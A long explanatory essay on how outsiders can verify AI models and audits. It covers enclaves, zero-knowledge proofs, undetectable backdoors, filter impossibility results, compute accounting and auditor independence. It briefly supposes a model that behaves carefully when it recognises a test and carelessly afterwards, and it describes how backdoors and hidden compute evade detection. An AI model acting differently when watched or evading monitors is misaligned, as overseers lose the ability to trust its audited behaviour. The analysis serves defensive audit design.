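1. An enclave starts a published program, creates a pair of encryption keys, and attests to the program and the public key.
2. The pharmacy and the auditor check this attestation. The pharmacy then encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the grading program.
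3. The enclave runs the test inside a further barrier, so that neither party's code can interfere with the rest of the system, and calculates a single overall score.
4. It signs a statement that contains the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading program. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When a customer asks a question, an enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. Otherwise, it returns the answer with an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and the audit score.

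The protocol has six security goals:

| Goal | What it means at the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The score comes from an approved version of the test |
| Confidentiality | The auditor can't copy the weights, and the pharmacy can't read the questions in advance |
| Transparency | Anyone can inspect and rebuild the enclave's program, and the hashes of the model and the test are public |
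| Statelessness | Nothing from one customer's session remains for the next |
| Output verifiability | A customer can confirm that the audited model wrote her answer |

The threat model, or list of attackers that a design should withstand, includes people who intercept or alter network messages. It also includes people who control the computer and can copy its memory, restore it to an earlier state, or exploit side channels (indirect clues such as timing). It excludes attacks that only stop the service, so the pharmacy could switch off the machine before a bad score appeared, although the auditor would notice that the run had ended without a result.

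Everyone has to trust the hardware's supplier, which was Amazon in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues expect memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access, but they also cite successful attacks on enclaves from other makers, including one that tampers with how a computer addresses its memory. The attestation identifies the software version, so customers can reject versions with known flaws. The parties could also repeat the audit on several makes of chip and let everyone choose which attestation to trust, but then a single broken enclave could leak the model.

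The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on an ordinary processor and produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a graphics processor without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the prototype with an ordinary processor without the enclave. If the assistant's answers average 200 tokens, the pharmacy could generate 10,000 of them for about $116 in under two weeks, which is acceptable for an audit. In live use, however, each customer would wait nearly two minutes for an answer.

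Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a graphics processor. Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with its own enclave. The protection reduced output by 15% when the model handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. Attesting to every answer therefore adds little overhead for a model that fits on a single chip. The largest models are harder to protect because they need several chips, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100's protection did not extend beyond one.

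### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It shows that somebody did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. Checking the proof can take far less work than repeating the computation. The easiest example to understand is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work.

Let *A* and *B* be square tables with 1,000 rows and columns, and let *C* be the product that a company claims to have calculated. Multiplying *A* and *B* again in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker instead picks a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and tests whether

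*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes only three million multiplications. If *C* is correct, the two sides always agree. If any entry is wrong, they agree only when *r* cancels the error. When each number in *r* is chosen at random from two billion possibilities, the chance of this is at most one in two billion.

Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks of this kind. The company first commits to every intermediate result. The software then derives the random numbers from a hash of that commitment, so the company can't know them in advance and choose errors that cancel out. Lookup tables handle the steps that aren't multiplications or additions. The system mixes in more random numbers to hide the weights, which makes the proof zero-knowledge.

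In 2024, zkLLM produced proofs for answers from models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to make the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extended proofs from single answers to whole audits. A company cryptographically commits to its training data and weights, then proves the result of an auditor's calculation on them without revealing either.

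By November 2026, proofs covered much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company has since released as open source (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). FlashProve works on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. One H100 can prove about 111 tokens a second when it processes 24 texts of 1,024 tokens at a time. According to Song, proving takes 71–93 times as long as a normal service takes to read the same text. The proof hides the weights. FlashProve's developers verified the protocol in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it.

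*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that proves 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents. If each of the pharmacy's 10,000 test conversations were this long, proving all of them would cost $640 and take one graphics processor about 11 days. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a secret model. This doesn't matter for an open model like Qwen.

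The two systems also differ in how much of an answer they cover. By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the highest-scoring one after a given text. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard, but doesn't check the random draw or whether the reply is complete. At the pharmacy, an answer missing its final warning about children would still pass. Sable covers both the random draw and where the answer stops.

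Proofs need exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. On two newer Qwen models, accuracy on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The whole-number version may well be good enough for customers, but the pharmacy has to serve it as well as audit it. If customers get the ordinary version instead, the proofs don't apply to the model they are using.

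Song's design tries to avoid this replacement. The service runs its usual model, and the proof checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. This guarantee is much weaker, because at the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens means a proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. So far, the complete process has produced proofs for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in about seven and a half minutes of GPU time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes another system, which proves only a sample of a model's layers and has completed a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters.

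### Which method suits the pharmacy?

| | Re-running a sample | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders have to trust | The auditor | The chip's manufacturer | The cryptography and the checking program |
| Who sees the weights | The auditor | Only the company | Only the company |
| Extra computing | One more run of each sampled answer | 3–15% less output from a graphics processor | 71–93 times the normal reading time (FlashProve) |
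| Main weakness | Honest re-runs differ slightly | Attacks on the chip | Cost, and a whole-number version of the model |

For now, only an enclave is cheap enough to cover every answer. The pharmacy could guard against a broken chip by also proving a small random sample. With Sable, proving 300 conversations a month would cost about $19, if customers were using the whole-number version.

Tang proposes combining all three methods. Developers would put a hash into each model's public name and make its answers exactly repeatable. They would run the published safety tests in an enclave that records complete transcripts. They would also place a copy of the model in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models surpass it on every risk that developers track. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular answers.

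The escrow would eventually let anyone repeat the tests, so a developer who falsified a result would expect to be caught. But it does not help a customer who needs to know today which model is advising her. The hash in the name also does not show which model produced her answer unless an attestation, a proof or a re-run connects the hash to that answer.

The assistant's actions need separate evidence. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only the model's computation for a single output. A dishonest provider could still invent a tool's output, such as the result of a database search. At the pharmacy, a proof that the model asked for 60 tablets doesn't show whether the order checker stopped the order. The checker is a short program, so the pharmacy could easily run it in an enclave and attest to each decision.

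### Why a genuine score can still mislead

*Toward High-Assurance AI* distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a computation ran as stated, that a system has a limited property, and that it is safe in the real world. Re-runs, attestations and proofs support the first. For example, if the auditor asks 10,000 easy questions about healthy adults, the pharmacy can get a perfect score with a valid attestation, but parents will learn nothing about the advice they would receive.

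Property B, that no answer contains dangerous dosing advice, raises a further problem because pharmacists have to grade the answers and can't work inside an enclave. The auditor could load a grading model into the enclave instead, but the attested score would then include that model's mistakes. It would be better for the enclave to release the answers with an attestation and for the two pharmacists to sign their verdicts. Outsiders would then know that the answers were genuine, but would still have to rely on the pharmacists' honesty and skill.

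An attestation for one run also doesn't show how many other runs there were, so the pharmacy could still test many versions privately and publish only a clean result. Entering each run in the public log before it starts partly solves this by making a missing score visible, but only for tests that the pharmacy registers.

A model that recognises tests could answer carefully during the audit and carelessly afterwards, even if the pharmacy never swaps it for another. Every attestation would still be valid, because the weights would match the committed ones.

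## What can no outside check establish?

Better tests might solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, but other gaps would remain however good the tests became. Some follow from theorems about what computers can decide, which are certain but cover less than people often claim. Others arise because cryptography can hide behaviour inside some models, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. The most common gap is that an auditor can examine only the evidence that exists and that somebody hands over.

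### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever orders too many tablets. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

The proof uses an older result by Alan Turing, that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were a perfect checker for property A, that no order exceeds the prescribed quantity. To find out whether program *P* stops on input *i*, we could write a new program that first runs *P* on *i*, without giving *P* access to the ordering system, and then orders 60 tablets against a prescription for 30. The new program breaks the rule if and only if *P* stops on *i*. The checker could therefore be used to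 decide whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved impossible.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a particular program may be easy to verify, as the pharmacy's order checker is. Some writers therefore go too far when they treat the theorem as proof that nobody can verify advanced AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), for example, concludes from the theorem that no verifier can certify the safe behaviour of a fully general AI over all inputs.

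Engineers can also work around the theorem by letting a verifier return "don't know", as one that uses interval bounds does when the bounds are too loose, or by accepting only programs that come with a proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building AI from operations already proved safe instead of examining an arbitrary model afterwards. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether its order form has a quantity field.

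Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a language model that reads and writes a limited number of tokens. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so a program could in principle try them all. In practice there are far too many, and verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required. The theorem comes closer to applying to an agent that can write and run its own programs.

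### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

If the pharmacy buys its filter for dangerous answers from an outside supplier, the supplier could build in a backdoor. This hidden mechanism would let anyone with a secret key reverse the filter's decision on a text by changing the text slightly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a buyer sometimes has no way to detect such a backdoor.

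A buyer with only black-box access to a classifier can never rule out a backdoor. A supplier can add one to any classifier so that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered version and the original disagree. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Even ten billion test questions would therefore not reveal the backdoor. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does.

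The result for white-box access is narrower. It covers only two ways of training simple classifiers with one hidden layer, and it relies on less familiar assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. For these classifiers, the supplier can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. The buyer can then inspect all the weights and training data and still find no sign of tampering.

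Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to deeper networks, but only those with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input and later layers that do not stretch or shrink differences too much. If the compression is strong, even someone with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish an altered network from an unaltered one. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets its holder change an input substantially and still get almost the same output. They also point out that in one of the 2022 designs, an attacker without the key can do better than one who has it, and they describe a 2024 extension to language models as far from practical.

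In most research on language models, attackers plant backdoors by adding doctored examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor has no cryptographic protection if the attacker's secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. If a model can learn the rule from the examples during training, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. But the defender must first obtain the examples, and the result covers reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

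### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

Somebody could rig a program to get a few sums wrong while adding all other numbers correctly. To calculate 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The user then asks for the sum of the results, 27 + 23. The program never receives 20 + 30, so it can't give a rigged answer to that sum. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

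The trick depends on the known structure of addition. The 2024 proofs likewise assume that the correct answers nearly follow a mathematical function of a known type, such as a polynomial. Good answers to customers' questions don't follow such a function, so the method doesn't yet help the pharmacy. Randomized smoothing isn't a reliable substitute, because a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers to every input close to a chosen one.

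### When a filter is weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit on filters that screen users' requests. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a language model for which someone can write harmful requests that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computing.

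This theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter may take as much compute to run as the model. If the model shares a secret key with the attackers, then under a weaker assumption no efficient filter works, even one as powerful as the model.

Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters on the model's answers, but the result matters only where harm is hard to judge from the answer. For example, a pharmacist can usually recognise dangerous dosing advice, but it is harder to notice when a long business plan subtly excludes certain customers.

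Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. This is a fair warning about open-ended harm, but it doesn't apply to every external check. The proof for the order checker still holds, even though that checker is also outside the model.

All these theorems show that a troublesome model can exist, not that anyone has built one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but they say that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real losses, as in 2016, when an attacker used one to steal over $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. A survey of existing models couldn't show how common undetectable backdoors are, because it wouldn't detect them.

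The evidence would have to come from the training instead. The 2022 paper suggests that a buyer could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This takes much more computing than ordinary training, and it works only if the buyer knows what the procedure should be. It also covers only the training run the supplier chooses to prove.

### Evidence that nobody handed over

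Suppose the pharmacy gives its auditor 10,000 answers, each with a valid attestation. The auditor can confirm every one, but needs an independent record of everything the assistant wrote to confirm that none are missing. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach could estimate what was missing only because they had a separate copy of the agents' messages.

Similarly, a developer may train several versions of a model and show the auditor only one, even though another revealed a danger or is still in use. Training history can also change what a test result means. For example, a model may help with a dangerous request because its safeguards never worked or because someone removed them with further training.

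Some AI systems are used only inside a company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include these systems because they can cause harm too. An auditor who tests the pharmacy's website will learn nothing about a second assistant that its staff use to write labels.

Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders also can't tell whether a company has withheld or softened its negative findings. If the pharmacy ran a trial that went badly and nobody wrote it down, an auditor has no document to request. An auditor's evidence also covers the system only up to the last check, so it wouldn't reveal whether the pharmacy loosened its filter the next morning.

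Motives are even harder to establish. If the pharmacy left questions about children out of its test, the reason may be that such questions are rare or that the assistant kept failing them. The test records would look the same either way. Emails and interviews can help, but people can agree in advance on what to say. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rule out serious deception only at the highest of their four assurance levels, which is not yet feasible.

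### Accounting for computing use

An auditor can narrow this gap by tracking something that hidden activity would have to use up, such as the pharmacy's tablets. Suppose wholesalers' invoices show that 10,000 tablets arrived, the logs show that 9,400 went to customers, and 600 are on the shelf. If the logged orders are real, the pharmacy can't have sent out any tablets without logging them.

For large AI models, the equivalent resource is computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose accounting for the use of AI chips, because electricity has many other uses and data and algorithms take up little space. Countries could then check one another's compliance with a treaty. Their scheme has to establish four things:

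1. The developer did the computing it declared, in the way it described.
2. The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale computing.
4. There are no large hidden data centres.

A cheat will target the part of the scheme that is easiest to evade, so the whole scheme is only about as strong as that part. Inspectors could confirm the declared work by re-running random segments of it on secured chips. They would also need sensors in the data centres, a record of each chip's owner and location, and a way to examine secret models without copying them. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but many of the necessary tools have not been built or tested.

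Power meters can miss undeclared work in a known data centre because the energy that an operation takes varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on an Nvidia A100 chip. Calculations with 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, while hidden calculations with 8-bit numbers could add as little as 0.51. An operator can therefore do the declared work in a way that takes less energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

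In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity and the meter could miss hidden work equal to another 116% of that capacity. The total can exceed 100% because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast. This calculation assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 41%. With the fullest set of extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the observed conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. If that figure held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the operator could hide the work of 5,900 chips.

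More detailed measurements can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by a graphics processor to detect model training hidden within work declared as answering users. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, 10,000 processors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The monitor also needs a reference recording made with no hidden training. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

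*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that stores hashes of all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that inspectors can later compare that traffic with the declared work. The device would not directly prevent hidden computing, but it would make the results harder to take out unnoticed.

Outside checks are probably weakest at finding hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them.

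Satellite images reliably reveal a site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly from its cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and doesn't look unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site equivalent to 10,000–100,000 H100s. Inspectors can already visit suspicious buildings, but they can't watch every building continuously.

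Splitting a project among small sites makes each one harder to find but requires more people to keep the secret. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a covert training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 host sites if each held only 16 chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors would therefore have to monitor virtually all the relevant chips to rule out secret AI research by existing models.

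Complete accounts could expose a large undisclosed training run or a heavily used internal system, but they would still leave some of the auditor's gaps open. Baker and colleagues have in mind computing on the scale of thousands of chips for several months, and a small company that retrains its filter on one chip in an afternoon would fall well below that. Changing the assistant's instructions or deleting an embarrassing report takes almost no computing. The auditor also couldn't tell from the accounts why anyone did these things.

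### Is the specification right, and is the remaining risk acceptable?

Baker and colleagues treat choosing a rule as a separate problem from checking compliance with it. Inspectors might confirm that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations, or that a model scored below a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. More inspection won't establish whether either limit keeps people safe.

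The pharmacy faces the same question about property A. An order for the full prescribed quantity satisfies it, even if the customer has just written that the last tablet gave her a rash. The proof is correct and the audit may be complete, but the pharmacy should probably have required orders to pause when a customer reports a reaction. An auditor can notice the omission and recommend a change, but someone must again judge whether the new rule covers enough.

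Suppose testing supports a limit of 30 dangerous answers a month for property B. Whether 30 is acceptable depends partly on facts, such as how serious the errors are and how many mistakes customers would make without the assistant. It also depends on how much risk to a few customers is worth accepting for the convenience of the rest, which the pharmacy or its regulator has to decide.

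## What must surround an audit for its findings to matter?

Suppose an auditor reports that the pharmacy's assistant gives about 20 dangerous answers a month to parents who ask about children's doses. The report protects children only if the pharmacy changes the assistant or someone makes it do so. The number could also be far too low if the pharmacy chose the questions, withheld the worst conversations or picked a lenient auditor. An audit's reliability and effect depend on five conditions, each of which makes up for something that tests, proofs and attestations can't do.

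| Condition | Technical limit it makes up for | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the company sets the criteria | No test or proof shows that a specification is the right one | A regulator decides how many dangerous answers a month are tolerable |
| The auditor has a right of access | Nobody can check evidence that the company keeps back | The auditor picks the conversations and shipping records |
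| The auditor doesn't depend on the company | An attestation shows that answers are genuine, not that the grading was honest | The pharmacy neither chooses nor pays the two pharmacists |
| The public can see the result | A valid score doesn't reveal the runs that a company kept to itself | Customers can look up which version the auditor tested and what went wrong |
| Someone has to act on the result | Measuring a failure rate doesn't lower it | The pharmacy must stop answering questions about children until it fixes the fault |

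Two audit schemes, one for factory pollution in India and one for hiring software in New York, show what happens when some of these conditions are missing.

### Who sets the criteria?

Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use in auditing leading AI companies. Existing rules mostly require a company to have a safety policy, without specifying much of its content. An auditor can then do little more than check whether the company keeps its own promises, so a company that promises little will pass easily.

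Detailed criteria can fail too, because they are subject to Goodhart's law and because official standards take years to update while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lasting general goals, with detailed tests that auditors choose and that change often.

New York City's law on hiring software requires audits but sets no minimum result. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to select applicants to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the impact ratio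 for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the city's law, though other discrimination laws would apply.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, concludes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

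For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues want the scope to be the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. An audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved of the company's many systems.
- The company changes the system's settings after the test.
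- Components that are safe separately become unsafe when someone combines them.
- The public product is well protected, but a thief could steal the model's weights from the company's own computers and run them without any safeguards.

### What can each level of audit detect?

A right of access can mean three weeks of querying a model or several years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much a particular audit rules out.

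| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Already, in early pilots |
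| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, interviews with staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
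| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, attestation by hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The two dates in 2027 were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

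The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, good or bad, so an AAL-3 audit could establish that a company's safeguards are poor. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

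The pharmacy would probably buy its model from one of these companies. An AAL-2 audit of the supplier would give the pharmacy some confidence in how the supplier works, but wouldn't cover the pharmacy's own instructions, filters and order software.

If a company refuses part of the access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

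### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm they hire and pay. As safeguards, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

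Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions, kept 240 under the old rules, and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
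2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

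To measure how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the 240 other plants. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

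The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The dishonesty therefore came mainly from incentives, not a lack of skill.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. The dirtiest plants had reason to fear honest reports because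 the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. The regulator was also unusually committed. It approved the changes under study and had members on the research team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, one of the study's funders.

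Much of the Gujarat experiment's design could work for AI. A second team can repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests if the company has committed to the exact files and kept a copy, so that both teams test the same system. At the pharmacy, two other pharmacists could regrade 2,000 of the 10,000 answers. Paying auditors for accuracy would be riskier, because whether advice is dangerous is partly a matter of judgement, and pharmacists might guess what their colleagues would decide. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 firms in the experiment's first year, but few organisations can examine a leading AI company.

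Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, with progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below those thresholds because there are so few leading developers to audit.

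### Should evaluators work inside the company?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify a slowdown. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

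The mathematician and auditor Maurice Chiodo called the proposal "extremely naive". He expects evaluators with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to become friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to question staff for months without getting to know them. AAL-3 requires an engagement of several years, because a short visit can't reveal how a company behaves when auditors are away. Auditors therefore seem to need some form of presence, and the question is how to offset its effects.

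Rotating the evaluators may not be enough, since Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant and most of the smoke readings were still wrong. Repeat checks by a team based elsewhere would probably do more. The Gujarat experiment is only indirect evidence, because its auditors visited each plant for about three days a year and had little chance to make friends there. It showed that money corrupts auditors and that better incentives help, but it didn't test how auditors are affected by working beside the people they audit.

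The other objection is to redaction. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to hold things back has already lost on safety. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei's terms allow less redaction than those OpenAI set for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, which let OpenAI remove almost any non-public information. But Amodei's terms would still let the company decide what counts as "proprietary", a word that can cover nearly everything an AI company does.

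Brundage and colleagues propose a way to handle redactions in audit reports. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Disputes about redaction would go to arbitration. Deciding what to redact would still take judgment, but the company would no longer make the final decision.

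### Who can see the result?

New York's law shows that a duty to publish audits achieves little when outsiders can't tell which employers have that duty. Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no automated hiring tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell which of these employers failed to comply.

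The results looked good in the reports that Wright and colleagues found, with 96% of the 386 impact ratios above 0.8. That doesn't show that hiring software in New York treats people fairly, because employers could have kept worse results to themselves.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find and concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because data were missing. In the earlier example, suppose another 20 applicants left the question about sex blank and the tool rejected all of them. The audit leaves them out and reports a ratio of 0.8 for women. But if all 20 were women, only 40 of 120 women advanced, and the true ratio is 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that the tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

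The city also doesn't collect the reports in one public place. Employers post them in different parts of their websites, and some replaced an old audit with a new one at the same address. Finding and processing the reports took six researchers hundreds of hours, which an ordinary applicant would never spend. A public register that records every audit when it starts and keeps old results would cheaply solve many of these problems.

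For AI systems, the register should also show whether a result still applies. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, reviewing the system after each major release or serious incident, and monitoring its settings automatically. A significant change would suspend or downgrade the certificate pending review. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as significant.

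### Who has to act, and who checks the checkers?

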